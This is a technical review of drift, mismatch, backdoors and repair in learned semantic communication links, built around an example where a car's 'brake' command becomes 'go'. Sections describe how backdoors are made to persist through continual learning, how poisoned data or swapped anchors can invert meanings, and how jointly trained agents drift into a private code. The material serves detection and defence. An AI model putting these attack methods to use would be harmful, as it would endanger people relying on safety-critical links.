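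If a month of training on empty motorways leaves an encoder sending both words at 90 degrees, no decoder can separate them, and "brake" is lost until someone retrains the encoder or restores an older copy. If both words instead turn by 48 degrees, they stay as far apart as before, and a decoder turned by the same angle would read both correctly. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by training a fresh decoder for the updated encoder on correctly labelled scenes. If the new decoder can recover "brake", the encoder had only changed the angle at which it sends the word.

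Preventing forgetting doesn't prevent mismatch. Replay, one common method, mixes old examples into each new round of training. This keeps "brake" distinct from "go", but an encoder and decoder that train together can still rotate their shared representation, since rotation leaves their loss unchanged. *Zero-Forget Preservation of Semantic Communication Alignment in Distributed AI Networks* (2024) sorts earlier work on mismatch into methods that retrain one or both networks and methods that transform the signal between them. Retraining for a new partner can cause a mismatch with an old one, unless the endpoint stores the change separately and can switch it off.

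Sometimes only one end has learned a meaning. *Transceiver Cooperative Learning-aided Semantic Communications Against Mismatched Background Knowledge Bases* (2023) gives the example of a transmitter that sends information about birds to a receiver that lacks the background knowledge to understand it. Sharing the missing data would help, but it would use bandwidth and reduce privacy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative learning for task-oriented semantic communications*, observe that current designs assume both ends trained on identical data.

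In *Prompt-Based Transceiver Cooperation for Semantic Communications with Domain-Incremental Background Knowledge*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2023) study the case where background knowledge grows one domain at a time. A prompt here is a small learned input that steers a network. If the network's weights stay fixed, learning a prompt for snowy roads can't erase what the network learned about dry ones. But the sender and receiver then have to share the prompts too. A receiver using the dry-road prompt may be unable to decode messages from a sender using the snow prompt, even though neither has lost anything it learned.

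### Sixteen small updates

Drift can also build up through updates that each look harmless. Suppose the decoder stays fixed, with its border at 45 degrees, and each update turns the encoder by 3 degrees. Before each release, an engineer compares the new encoder with the one it replaces. Their cosine similarity is always 0.9986, so an alarm set to sound below 0.99 never goes off.

| Updates | Total turn | Similarity to previous version | Similarity to first version | "Brake" on a clean channel | "Brake" misread at 11 dB |
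|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | – | 1 | brake | 0.02% |
| 5 | 15° | 0.9986 | 0.966 | brake | 0.6% |
| 10 | 30° | 0.9986 | 0.866 | brake | 10% |
| 15 | 45° | 0.9986 | 0.707 | on the border | 50% |
| 16 | 48° | 0.9986 | 0.669 | go | 60% |

The sixteenth update changes what the car does, but it is no larger than the first. Multiplying the sixteen similarities in the engineer's records wouldn't reveal the problem either. The product is 0.978, far above the true figure of 0.669, because the angles add up and the cosine of their sum is not the product of their cosines. The engineer needs to compare every update with the same reference.

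Errors caused by channel noise give some warning in this example. After ten updates, the receiver already misreads one "brake" in ten at a signal-to-noise ratio of 11 decibels.

The example also assumes that every update turns the encoder the same way. If each turn were equally likely to go either way, sixteen updates would typically add up to only 12 degrees, and reaching 45 degrees would take about 225 updates. Drift is therefore much more dangerous when something pushes it steadily in one direction, such as a lasting change in the data or an attacker who poisons every update. Finding out whether real semantic encoders drift in this way would take measurements across many successive versions of one system.

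### Retraining the receiver on new pictures

Si, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Deployment Fine-Tunable Semantic Communication*, measured how much a link improves when it is updated after deployment. Their sender encodes each picture as the index numbers of entries in two shared codebooks, which reduces it to 3% of its original size. They trained the system on four collections of pictures, including faces and everyday objects, then adapted it to four others.

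In the first method, the encoder stays frozen. The sender transmits up to 5% of the new pictures in their original form, and the receiver adjusts its decoder to reproduce them. Both ends also update their codebooks. They start with identical copies, run the same frozen encoder on the same pictures and compute the same corrections, so the copies should stay identical.

This works only if the receiver gets exactly the picture the sender used. If a picture arrives damaged, the two ends compute different corrections, and codebook entry 17 may begin to have a slightly different meaning at each end. The design limits this mismatch by restoring the original codebooks at both ends before each round of tuning.

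The second method needs no original pictures. The receiver decodes a signal, runs the result through its own copy of the sender's encoder, and adjusts the decoder until the re-encoded signal matches the received one. The table gives image quality (PSNR, in decibels) on a noiseless channel.

| New pictures | Before tuning | Tuned with originals | Tuned without originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 35.33 | 38.49 | 35.89 |
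| Street scenes | 31.20 | 31.98 | 31.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.10 | 42.90 | 37.15 |
| Naruto cartoons | 35.59 | 38.50 | 35.67 |

Tuning with originals improved results on every collection, by 0.8 to 3.2 decibels. But sending 5% of a collection uncompressed takes more capacity than sending all of it at 3% of its size, so the update is worthwhile only if the sender will keep transmitting that kind of picture.

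Si and colleagues report that tuning without originals beat the untuned model by 0.2 to 2.5 decibels on the four collections. In their results, those figures match the gains over a different baseline, a model trained only on the new pictures. Against the untuned model, the method gained at most 0.6 decibels on three collections and lost 5 decibels on CIFAR-10. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, it did worse than the untuned model on all four.

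Synchronisation is easier when the encoder is frozen, because its code doesn't change. If the sender later changed its encoder, the receiver's copy would be out of date, and the second method would train the decoder to fit a code no longer in use. The published scores measure performance on each collection only after tuning for that collection, so they don't show how much worse a decoder performs on faces after being tuned for X-rays.

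### Learning without the right answers

Deployed receivers rarely have access to the sender's intended message, so several designs learn from received signals alone. *O2SC* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) freezes both the encoder and the decoder and adds two networks that learn during service. One cleans up the estimate of the radio channel, and the other cleans up the decoded picture.

Each network trains on the single noisy sample it has to clean. The software hides random pixels, and the network learns to predict them from those that remain. Neighbouring pixels reveal a lot about the hidden part of the picture but little about the noise there, so the network reproduces the picture and leaves out the noise. Training first on 50 earlier samples gives it a good starting point.

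In one simulation, the receiver began to move at the fourth frame. A conventional denoiser for the channel estimate, trained in advance for the original position, performed much worse by the eighth and ninth frames, while the one in O2SC remained stable. Here O2SC is adapting to the radio channel, not to new meanings. If there is a stopped car on the road but the decoder outputs a picture of an empty road, the added network will return a cleaner picture of an empty road. Zhang, Kang and colleagues leave changes in the source data to future research.

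*Online Learning for Wireless Image Semantic Transmission in Vehicular Networks* (2025) also adapts to the channel, but by updating network weights in a single step from live channel samples. This is fast, though if the update changes the code, the other end has to change to match just as quickly.

*Domain-Generalized Adaptive Semantic Communication for Collaborative Perception* (2026) lets a receiver adapt to new surroundings without labels by training only a small adapter at the receiving end. Sending out new encoder weights would use bandwidth, and senders that adapt independently "risk drifting into incompatible code spaces". *Anchor-Aided Multi-User Semantic Communication with Adaptive Decoders* (2026) also places adaptation at the decoders.

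The adapter learns partly by entropy minimisation, which makes a network more certain of whatever it already predicts. This helps when the prediction is right. Suppose a receiver trains this way after every 3-degree turn in the example above. It starts from a correct reading each time, so its border can follow the encoder. If it first trains after the sixteenth turn, it starts out giving "brake" a 52% probability of being "go", and training pushes that probability up. As safeguards, the method learns only from the parts of the signal that it estimates to be reliable, and it holds features close to prototypes from the original training data. The first safeguard wouldn't help here, because a rotated signal can arrive intact.

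### Do backdoors survive later training?

The experiments on backdoored image links stopped when training ended, so they left open whether later clean data would remove the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) studied that question in image and text classifiers, but not in a communication system.

The models usually learned five or ten tasks in sequence, and the attacker normally planted the backdoor during the first. Of the six continual-learning methods used, four discourage changes to what the model learned earlier, and two replay old or artificially generated examples.

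Three existing kinds of backdoor faded as training continued. In one example on CIFAR-10, a clean-label backdoor had failed by the second task, a fixed patch by the third and a varying patch by the fourth. The attacks failed without any defence because learning new tasks changed the weights the triggers depended on.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani then designed two backdoors to persist as a model learns new tasks. One is hidden in reused training code, where it alters the loss for every task. The other requires control of the training for only one task, and plants the trigger in the neurons that matter most for that task. These neurons change little in later training because different tasks mostly rely on different neurons. In one measurement, their weights shifted by 0.05 on average over four further tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons.

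The single-task attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average, and 82% in the worst combination of model, data and learning method. In a text classifier, it still worked 85% of the time on the last of ten tasks. When the attackers planted the trigger in random neurons instead, the backdoor failed from the second task on. The durable version lowered average accuracy by about 4% to 5% in most groups of tests, which a careful developer might notice.

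Both durable attacks require more access than data poisoning. Someone who can only add images to a dataset can't rewrite the loss or choose which neurons store the trigger. Continual learning is a partial defence against that attacker, as long as updates don't keep reintroducing the poison. A replay memory that contained poisoned examples would reintroduce it automatically.

Further clean training may not remove a backdoor from a semantic link, because designs that freeze the encoder to keep the two ends synchronised also preserve any backdoor inside it. If a poisoned encoder gives a marked picture exactly the same code as a handwritten 5, the decoder receives the same input for both, so no amount of clean training at the receiver can recover the original picture.

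### Agents that develop a private language

Freezing one endpoint keeps the code fixed. When both endpoints keep training together, they can still communicate with each other while their code drifts away from the one other endpoints use. Researchers who study language-using agents call this language drift.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one agent to translate French into English and a second to translate that English into German, so the English served as the transmitted signal. Both agents first learned from human translations, then trained together for a reward that depended only on the final German. Their messages drifted away from good English even as the pair got better at the task.

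An English speaker reading the messages would be like a third car whose decoder had not taken part in the training. This matters for designs such as VLM-CSC, in which the transmitter describes an image in text. Anyone who knows the language can understand the text at first, but further joint training can make its ordinary meaning less reliable.

Lee, Cho and Kiela found that two constraints together worked best. A language model rewarded messages that looked like English, and a second term rewarded messages that matched a picture of the scene. With the first constraint alone, a fluent sentence about the wrong thing would still be rewarded. The second ties the words to something outside the two agents, and a private code lacks that tie.

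### New encoders that old decoders can read

Image search has a similar problem with old and new versions. A search service stores an embedding, a list of numbers much like a latent representation, for every picture in its collection. When engineers train a better network, its embeddings don't match the stored ones, and the service has to process the whole collection again.

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) proposed backward-compatible training as a remedy in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*. The new network trains with a new classifier, but its loss also measures how well the old, fixed classifier handles the new embeddings. In their face recognition experiments, the service could compare new embeddings with old ones without reprocessing its collection.

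Applied to a communication link, the loss would be

L = L(E_new, D_new) + λ · L(E_new, D_old)

Here E_new and D_new are the updated encoder and decoder, D_old is a decoder already in service, and λ sets how much compatibility matters. The second term breaks the symmetry that allows a jointly trained pair to rotate freely. The loss rises if an update rotates "brake" towards the old border.

The loss has to include the oldest decoder still in use as D_old. If each version only has to suit the decoder released just before it, and decoders change as well, the code can still drift far in small steps. Compatibility can also make it harder to add new meanings, because an old decoder may be unable to represent them. If the old pair had learned a poisoned meaning, the second term would help to preserve it.

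### Phones and networks from different makers

Mobile standards bodies are already dealing with a learned code whose encoder and decoder may come from competing companies. A phone measures the radio channel and reports the result to the base station, which uses it to direct its signal. These reports, called channel state information (CSI), take up capacity. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a "two-sided model" that compresses them, with a neural encoder in the phone and the matching decoder on the network side.

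3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, studied this use in Releases 18 and 19. The study's objectives included easing or resolving the problems of training across vendors, with a checkpoint in September 2024. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (February 2026) recorded that the technique had moved to normative work, in which engineers write binding specifications. That work belongs to the 5G-Advanced part of Release 20. The 6G part consists only of studies (Jain and Chen, 2026, *3GPP Release 20*).

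3GPP's *FL summary # 1 for inter-vendor training collaboration* (2025) lists two approaches to pairing. Direction C fully specifies a public reference model, so each company can train its own half against it. Direction A standardises only the encoder's structure and has companies exchange trained parameters. This leaves more room for improvement, but every new set of parameters creates another version for both sides to track. In October 2025, Direction C's reference model still depended on a later checkpoint and on feedback from the group responsible for testing.

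Versioning is less settled. In a 3GPP summary of company positions on testing, the Korea Testing Laboratory observed that the four proposed ways of identifying a model do not indicate when a new model takes effect. This is one participant's view, not a decision, but it describes the same gap as in the 48-degree update. A base station may have a correct record of which two encoders a phone has and still apply the wrong decoder to reports sent around the time of the switch. Marking every report with its version would close the gap, but would use up a little of the capacity that compression saves.

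Monitoring is more developed for models that run at one end. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025), a review of Releases 16 to 20, describes standard interfaces for transferring models and tracking their performance, but lists low-overhead monitoring and the detection of changed environments as open problems. The testing group had agreed to prioritise checking models after activation through performance monitoring, and one proposal in the 3GPP summary was to clarify whether that agreement covered two-sided models.

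Comparing a phone's original measurement with what the network decoded can reveal a misread channel report, and such an error mainly reduces signal quality and speed. A semantic link that carries a command such as "brake" would need the same agreement on which models are paired and when each switch happens, with much less room for error.

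## How can a change of meaning be detected when the signal looks normal?

If the receiver decodes a clean signal as "go" when the sender meant "brake", nothing in the signal shows the error. Detecting it requires a comparison with something outside the signal, and every such comparison relies on something that is assumed to be trustworthy. Some comparisons reveal only that the sender and receiver no longer agree, while others can also reveal that both learned the same wrong meaning.

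| What the tester compares | Reveals disagreement between the ends? | Reveals an error that both ends share? | What the tester must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples with clean samples | No | Sometimes, before the models learn it | The clean samples and the encoder that compares them |
| Current models with a fixed earlier version | Yes, if the test covers both ends | Only if the models learned it after that version | The earlier version |
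| Two endpoints on the same anchors | Yes, for meanings that the anchors cover | No | Honest reports from both ends |
| Decoded outputs with the task's results | Yes | Yes | An independent measurement of the result |

### Screening the training data

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (February 2025), Wei, Jiang and colleagues tested a detector meant to remove poisoned samples before training. An operator first trains an encoder and decoder on trusted data. Users then upload more images for a second round of training, and the detector screens these uploads.

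The reference set consists of 10,000 clean MNIST digits. The clean encoder turns each digit into a latent vector, and the detector stores the average vector v̄ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the vectors normally vary. It then gives each uploaded image, with latent vector v, a score called the Mahalanobis distance:

S = √((v − v̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − v̄))

The score measures distance in units of normal variation. A small shift raises the score a lot if clean images hardly vary in that direction. The detector discards every image whose score exceeds a threshold.

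For the attack, the experimenters put a watermark on images of the digit 4 and relabelled them as 1. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 5% to 50% and tried three threshold rules. The table gives the result for the first rule with 5% of the data poisoned. The results for the other two rules appear to come from the run with 10% poisoned.

| Threshold | Poisoned images found | Accuracy over all images | Clean images wrongly discarded |
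|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average clean distance | 100% | 96.46% | about 3.7% |
| Largest clean distance | 78.6% | 98.28% | none |
| 98th percentile of clean distances | 100% | 99.06% | about 1% |

Wei and colleagues prefer the 98th percentile. They don't report false alarms separately, but when the detector finds every poisoned image, its only errors are clean images wrongly flagged, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the accuracy. These rates are approximate because some of the published accuracies don't fit the stated shares of poisoned data. With 30% of images poisoned and a fifth of those missed, accuracy could not exceed 94%, but the paper reports more than 97%.

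A 1% false-alarm rate can do harm even if each false alarm only discards a training image, because the detector discards the images furthest from the average rather than a random 1%. If one picture in a hundred shows a snowy road, the detector could remove all of them. Median-based filters have the same problem with honest outliers.

The detector also does not use the label. It finds the watermark because the watermark moves the latent vector. If an attacker relabels ordinary "brake" scenes as "go" without marking them, their latent vectors do not change, so they all pass. The faint patterns in Zhou and colleagues' follow-up attack might pass too, since they change each pixel very little, but Wei and colleagues tested only one watermark.

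This method works only if the encoder from the first round is clean. In the backdoor experiments described earlier, the attackers poisoned the main training run, so the defender would have had no clean encoder. Meng and colleagues list an alternative from general machine learning that scores samples using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which data varies most. They call it promising for semantic communication, but this is a recommendation, not a test result.

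### A reference that stays fixed

An engineer can monitor the models themselves by storing a set of anchors with their latent representations and correct readings, then running the same anchors through every new version. In the example of sixteen 3-degree updates, comparing each version with the first would set off the 0.99 alarm thirteen updates before "brake" turns into "go". This would happen at the third update, when the total turn is 9 degrees and the similarity is 0.988.

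The alarm would also sound if the encoder and decoder had turned by 9 degrees together, which is harmless. The engineer therefore needs to compare the decoded readings as well as the latent points. If the points have moved but the readings are the same, the new version is safe as long as both ends install it. If a reading has changed, either the new version is wrong or someone has deliberately corrected the old one.

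Stored readings can expose an error that both ends share. If poisoned updates teach the whole system that a stopped car means "go", the stored reading for that scene is still "brake". The method fails if the stored readings came from a reference version that had already learned the false meaning, or if no anchor shows the affected scene.

In the closest published test, Wang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and varied the pictures, so any change in the encoder's output had to come from the pictures. They took an image codec trained on DIV2K, a collection of photographs, and ran it on pictures from the 365 scene categories of Places365. The drift score described earlier predicted the relative loss of image quality with a typical error of 7 percentage points. Monitoring for changed meanings requires the reverse, running successive encoders on fixed pictures, which they did not test.

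Their score could also fail to detect slow drift. It rates each new distance by how far it lies from the average of a buffer of past distances. This step, together with a correction for very small and very large values, raised the fit on training data from an R² of 0.57 to 0.76. But if the buffer holds only recent distances, gradual drift raises the average along with the new distances, so they don't look unusual. Freezing the buffer would prevent this.

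The tool that scores meaning also has to stay fixed. Ericsson researchers Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) point out in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* that these scores often come from another neural network, such as a language model that compares two sentences. If someone updates that network, the scores can change even though the link has not.

### Decoder disagreement

A tester can also give the same signal to two decoders and compare their outputs. Whether this reveals a change in meaning depends on where the second decoder is. In the 50-degree example, only the encoder turned, so a receiver that compares its decoder with a saved copy finds no disagreement, because both decode the turned signal as "go". A sender with a copy of the receiver's decoder can decode its own signal before transmission and see that "brake" comes out as "go".

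The sender's copy of the decoder has to match the one the receiver is using. If the sender updates its encoder and its copy together but the receiver misses the update, the sender's test passes but the receiver misreads the message. Two decoders that learned from the same poisoned data will also agree on the planted meaning.

Mobile phones face a version of this problem when they send compressed channel reports. Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues explain in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* that the phone has only a light encoder, so it has no access to the base station's reconstruction. A full copy of the decoder would make the phone considerably more complex.

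Companies in 3GPP have discussed letting the phone estimate the quality of the reconstruction instead, either directly or with a simplified "proxy decoder". In February 2026 the moderator noted that only a few companies had evaluated this, and proposed just studying it. If companies rejected even that, the moderator intended to record a lack of consensus. One argument in favour was that the network could check the phone's estimator through its own monitoring, so the frequent estimates would depend on less frequent checks that use more resources.

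In their survey, Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring "latent trust drift", in which a decoder's predictions gradually diverge because of desynchronisation or poisoned background knowledge. They also suggest attaching a measure of decoder disagreement to each output to indicate how far to rely on it. Latent trust drift is worth measuring, but they give no formula for it, no alarm threshold and no experiment that detects it, so it is not yet a detection method.

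### Comparing the message with what happened

Evidence from outside the link can expose both kinds of failure. If a car decodes "go" but its own radar shows a stopped vehicle ahead, the message is wrong whether or not the sender's decoder would have read it the same way. But the radar can't check the message when a lorry hides the stopped vehicle, which is when the warning is most valuable.

For channel reports, the base station can schedule extra reference signals, sent by itself or by the phone, so the receiver can measure the channel. The quality score is the squared cosine similarity between the true and reconstructed channel, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction. The extra signals use some of the capacity that the compression was meant to save.

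Huang and colleagues simulated a move from a small urban cell to a large one. Switching to a model trained for the large cell improved the similarity score by about 10%. They warn that the score can rise after such a move even if the old model stays in use, because channels in the large cell are less complex. An alarm that waits for the score to fall would therefore miss the mismatch. They recommend monitoring the statistics of the input as well as the quality of the output.

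Many receivers have no independent result to compare with, so some tests judge the output on its own, for example by using a language model to score how natural a sentence is. Tavakolian and colleagues warn that a reconstructed image can look realistic and score well while containing the wrong objects. Tests on text have the same weakness, and the fluent but wrong sentence about "our principles for democracy" quoted earlier would probably pass.

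These tests can also be too slow. Tavakolian and colleagues note that a score which takes several seconds to compute is useless for an application with a delay budget of milliseconds. A braking system could run such a test in the background to find a faulty model, but the result would come too late to stop the first wrong message.

### What hashes and signatures establish

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice two different files never produce the same one. A common type is 32 bytes long, so two cars can check whether they hold the same 50-megabyte model by exchanging 32 bytes. This would immediately identify the car that missed eight rounds of updates, without any test messages.

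A digital signature shows who approved a file and, if it also covers the version number, prevents the replay of old codebooks described earlier. Chen and colleagues recommend distributing codebooks securely, validating their versions and checking the integrity of the entry numbers that the sender transmits. They also warn that an attacker can create a lasting mismatch by tampering with the exchange in which two endpoints agree on a version, so this exchange needs authentication too. Encrypting it also helps, because unencrypted version tags can reveal what a system is doing.

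These checks establish that both ends hold the files the operator intended, but not that the files carry the intended meaning. If the operator unknowingly trained the models on scenes in which a stopped car means "go", the operator will sign the poisoned files, the hashes will match and every version number will be correct.

A hash also doesn't show whether an encoder and a decoder fit together, because they are different files with different hashes. Someone has to keep a record of which ones belong together. 3GPP's pairing identifier serves this purpose for channel reports. According to Huang and colleagues, it confirms the origin of the encoder and decoder, namely that both were trained with the same reference model, dataset or set of parameters. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* describes an over-the-air trial that matched models by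 a similar index, with one network decoder serving several phone encoders. The paper still lists performance monitoring among the things a real system will need.

Different hashes don't prove disagreement either. The harmless swap of two filters described earlier changes both files. In federated systems with private layers, every client has a different hash by design. A hash can confirm that the shared layers match there, but only a test of the complete link can check the rest.

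### How many probes does it take?

A probe is a test message for which the tester already has the correct reading. If a receiver misreads a share p of all messages, the chance that it reads n random probes correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Share of messages misread | Probes for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Probes for a 99% chance |
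|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

On a link that carries ten messages a second, sending 2,995 probes takes five minutes if every message is a probe, and more than eight hours if only one in a hundred is. In the second case, the receiver misreads about 297 real messages before the probes are finished. The count starts again after every update, because correct readings from the old version are not evidence about the new one.

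These numbers apply only if a working link never misreads a probe. Suppose noise already causes errors in 1% of messages and a faulty update raises this to 1.1%. The increase is again one message in 1,000, but the tester now has to tell two similar error rates apart. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the change, this takes about 112,000 probes. On a digital link, the tester can avoid most of the extra probes by counting only those that pass the checksum, because the channel can't have caused any errors that remain.

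Choosing the probes carefully reduces the number needed by far more. If "brake" makes up one message in a hundred and the receiver misreads a tenth of them, the overall error rate is one in 1,000. For a 95% chance of finding the fault, random probing needs 2,995 messages, whereas probing only with "brake" messages needs 29. A tester should therefore set a separate quota for each meaning that matters, including rare ones. Each quota should also cover varied scenes, because the attack described earlier on one range of braking distances would affect only "brake" scenes between 25 and 30 metres.

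This formula is unreliable for backdoors because it depends on how often the receiver misreads the probes, which can differ from how often it misreads real traffic. If no probe contains the trigger, the receiver can read a million of them correctly and still have a backdoor. A trigger of 16 black or white pixels would appear in a given place in one out of 65,536 random patterns, so it would take about 196,000 random probes to have a 95% chance of including it. Real triggers can be much more complex, and these odds don't apply to photographs, which are not random patterns.

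A defender can more easily find a trigger that already occurs on the road, as in the CSBA attack on vehicles, by using independently labelled probes from recent traffic. A trigger in the radio signal affects a probe only while the attacker is transmitting. For other backdoors, a defender has to search for the trigger or examine the model's internal behaviour, as Zhou and colleagues did when they pruned filters.

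Probes should also stay secret. An attacker who knows them can add them to the poisoned training data with correct answers, so that the poisoned model reads them correctly. Secrecy is awkward in a car, because the car must not brake in traffic in response to a probe. One solution is to identify a message as a probe only after the decoder has read it but before the car acts on it. This adds a short delay to every message.

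### Attack or ordinary change?

Tavakolian and colleagues list five causes that can look alike from outside: a bad channel, mismatched knowledge bases, content invented by the model, drift in its representations, and conditions that differ from training. They argue that drift undermines ordinary network monitoring, which treats any departure from a stable baseline as a fault. If the baseline moves, the operator can't easily tell a fault from expected change.

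Holding most of the system fixed narrows down the cause. Running new pictures through a frozen encoder reveals a change in the data, and running old anchors through a new encoder reveals a change in the mapping. Pilots, which are radio signals the receiver already knows, reveal a change in the channel without involving either network. *Domain-Generalizable Semantic Communications With Pilot-Assisted Adaptation over Wireless Channels* (2026) makes a similar distinction between shifts in what the sender observes and shifts in the channel. Huang and colleagues give a practical reason for this distinction. A falling signal-to-noise ratio makes channel predictions less accurate even when the model still suits its surroundings, and replacing the model then does not help.

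None of these tests shows whether a problem was caused deliberately. Poisoned pictures and pictures of a newly opened road both appear as a change in the data. A jammed download and a flat battery both leave a car with an old model.

Other evidence can make an attack seem more or less likely. Snow usually affects many cars in one region at once, whereas a few new accounts all uploading changes to "brake" would be suspicious. Records of who supplied each sample and update are therefore useful. But the only honest car in a snowy region also stands out, and a patient attacker can spread poisoned data over many accounts.

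If attacks are rare, most alarms will have innocent causes. Suppose one update in 1,000 carries an attack, and a monitor catches 95% of attacks but also raises an alarm on 5% of the other updates because of ordinary drift. Fewer than 2% of its alarms then come from attacks. An operator who treats every alarm as an attack will mostly exclude honest participants. Treating every alarm as drift would be correct 98% of the time but would miss every attack.

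Many changes do no harm, so some alarms need no response. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) includes a wireless example in which a receiver must decide when to remeasure the channel's statistics. Measuring too often wastes pilots and computation, and measuring too late causes decoding errors. The same choice arises in retraining a semantic link, where an unnecessary update may also desynchronise the transmitter and receiver.

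When a critical meaning has changed, the receiver should immediately stop acting on the learned reading of that message, whatever the cause. For channel reports, Huang and colleagues list returning to a conventional, non-AI method as one option. A car could similarly switch to a standard code with a fixed entry for "brake".

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. A receiver that missed an update needs the correct file, not more training. A model that meets a new kind of road needs examples of that kind of road, but if those examples are poisoned, training on them completes the attack. Wang and colleagues used simple strategies as baselines, including one that updates the codec more often as the drift score rises. An attacker who uploaded unusual data to such a system would make it train on that data sooner. The operator should therefore find out where the data came from before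 letting an alarm start retraining.

Attackers could also set off the alarm repeatedly to force a link back to conventional transmission and take away the bandwidth savings. To prevent constant switching, Huang and colleagues mention hysteresis, which means setting a stricter limit for resuming the learned model than for leaving it. For example, a link might stop using the model when more than 1% of probes fail and resume only when fewer than 0.2% do. Sending a picture conventionally may take many times the capacity, but a command such as "brake" takes only a few bits, so a car could always send a conventional copy alongside the learned message and compare the two.

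## How can endpoints be brought back into agreement?

The most direct repair is to retrain both ends together, at least briefly. This can even restore a meaning that the encoder no longer distinguishes. But Hüttebräucker, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) warn in *RIS-aided Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization* that retraining several large networks can use more energy and bandwidth than semantic communication saves, and that companies may be unable or unwilling to change their models. *Soft Partitioning of Latent Space for Semantic Channel Equalization* calls constant relearning infeasible in networks where energy and bandwidth are scarce.

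Semantic channel equalisation leaves both networks unchanged and puts a small correction T between them. With E_A for the sender's encoder and D_B for the receiver's decoder, the link computes

x̂ = D_B(T(E_A(x)))

The sender can apply T before transmission, the receiver can apply it afterwards, or each can do part of it. Applying T works for networks already in service, unlike backward-compatible training, which shapes a new encoder while it learns.

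### Repairing the 50-degree rotation

In the two-word example, the updated encoder sends "brake" as (0.64, 0.77) and "go" as (−0.77, 0.64), while the old decoder still uses (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose both ends hold the same picture of a stopped car and the same picture of a clear road, and the receiver knows where the old encoder placed them. These two pictures are the anchors. The receiver writes the points it receives as the columns of a matrix X, and the points its decoder uses as the columns of Y:

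X = [0.64 −0.77; 0.77 0.64],  Y = [1 0; 0 1]

It then looks for the orthogonal matrix O, a rotation or reflection, that brings the received points closest to the decoder's:

minimise ‖Y − OX‖² subject to OᵀO = I

Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. A singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as UΣWᵀ, where U and W are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal. The best map is O = UWᵀ. In this example YXᵀ is already orthogonal, so it is the answer:

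O = [0.64 0.77; −0.77 0.64]

This matrix rotates every point back by 50 degrees. Both anchors and every other scene that the update rotated land exactly on the decoder's points. The map preserves lengths, so it doesn't amplify noise.

The "brake" picture alone would not have been enough, because a reflection would fit it as well as the correct rotation does. That reflection sends "go" to (0, −1), which the decoder reads as "brake". To determine an orthogonal map completely, the receiver needs at least as many anchors as the latent representation has dimensions.

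### When someone swaps the anchors

Now suppose that someone exchanges the labels of the two anchors, so that the receiver pairs the sender's "brake" with its own "go". The columns of Y change places, and the best map becomes

O = [−0.77 0.64; 0.64 0.77]

This matrix is also orthogonal and fits both anchors with zero error. But it sends "brake" to (0, 1), so the decoder now reads every "brake" as "go" and vice versa, whereas the link delivered "go" correctly before the repair.

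The receiver could refuse reflections, which would rule out this map. However, honest retraining can also produce reflections, so the rule would block some correct repairs. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who relabels three commands on three separate axes in a cycle, because the false map is then a rotation.

Adding a correct anchor may not be enough to fix the map. A third anchor could be a correctly paired picture of another stopped car, which the old encoder placed 20 degrees from "brake" on the side towards "go". No orthogonal map would fit all three anchors, and the best-fitting one would still make the decoder read both stopped cars as "go". Its error would be 0.28 for each swapped anchor and 0.58 for the correct one, so a receiver that discarded the worst-fitting anchor would discard the only correct one.

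A small fitting error therefore shows that the anchors are consistent with one another, not that the meaning is right.

### A separate map for each meaning

One rotation is enough only if the two latent spaces have the same shape. Sana and Calvanese Strinati designed their 2023 equaliser for less convenient cases. It uses their measure of overlap between the two ends' regions, described earlier, but calculates it after a map T has moved the sender's points:

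ρ_ij(T) = μ(P_i ∩ T⁻¹(Q_j)) / μ(P_i)

Here P_i is one of the sender's regions, Q_j is one of the receiver's, and μ is the probability of a set of messages.

Each map has the form T(x) = Ax + b. To fit it, Sana and Calvanese Strinati use optimal transport, which pairs the points of one region with those of another so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. A picture only has to land in the right region, not on the receiver's point for that same picture. The designer can also pull the target points towards the middle of their region. This makes the message more resistant to noise but removes detail, such as handwriting style.

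The sender holds a codebook of such maps, one for each of its regions. For a new message it estimates the probability u_i that the message belongs to region i, then picks the map with the highest expected success:

k* = argmax_k Σ_i u_i ρ_i(T_k)

where ρ_i(T_k) is the share of region i that map k carries to the correct target. Suppose the sender is 60% sure that a digit is a 3 and 40% sure that it is an 8. A map that works only for 3 scores 0.6, and one that works only for 8 scores 0.4. A compromise map that works 70% of the time for both scores 0.7, so the sender chooses that one.

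Without correction, the link from the digit sender to the odd-or-even receiver had an accuracy of 40.4%. With ten maps, fitted to 1,000 samples from the sender's side and 5,000 from the receiver's, accuracy reached about 90% even at 0 decibels, where signal and noise are equally strong. That is close to the matched pair's 94.4% on an error-free channel.

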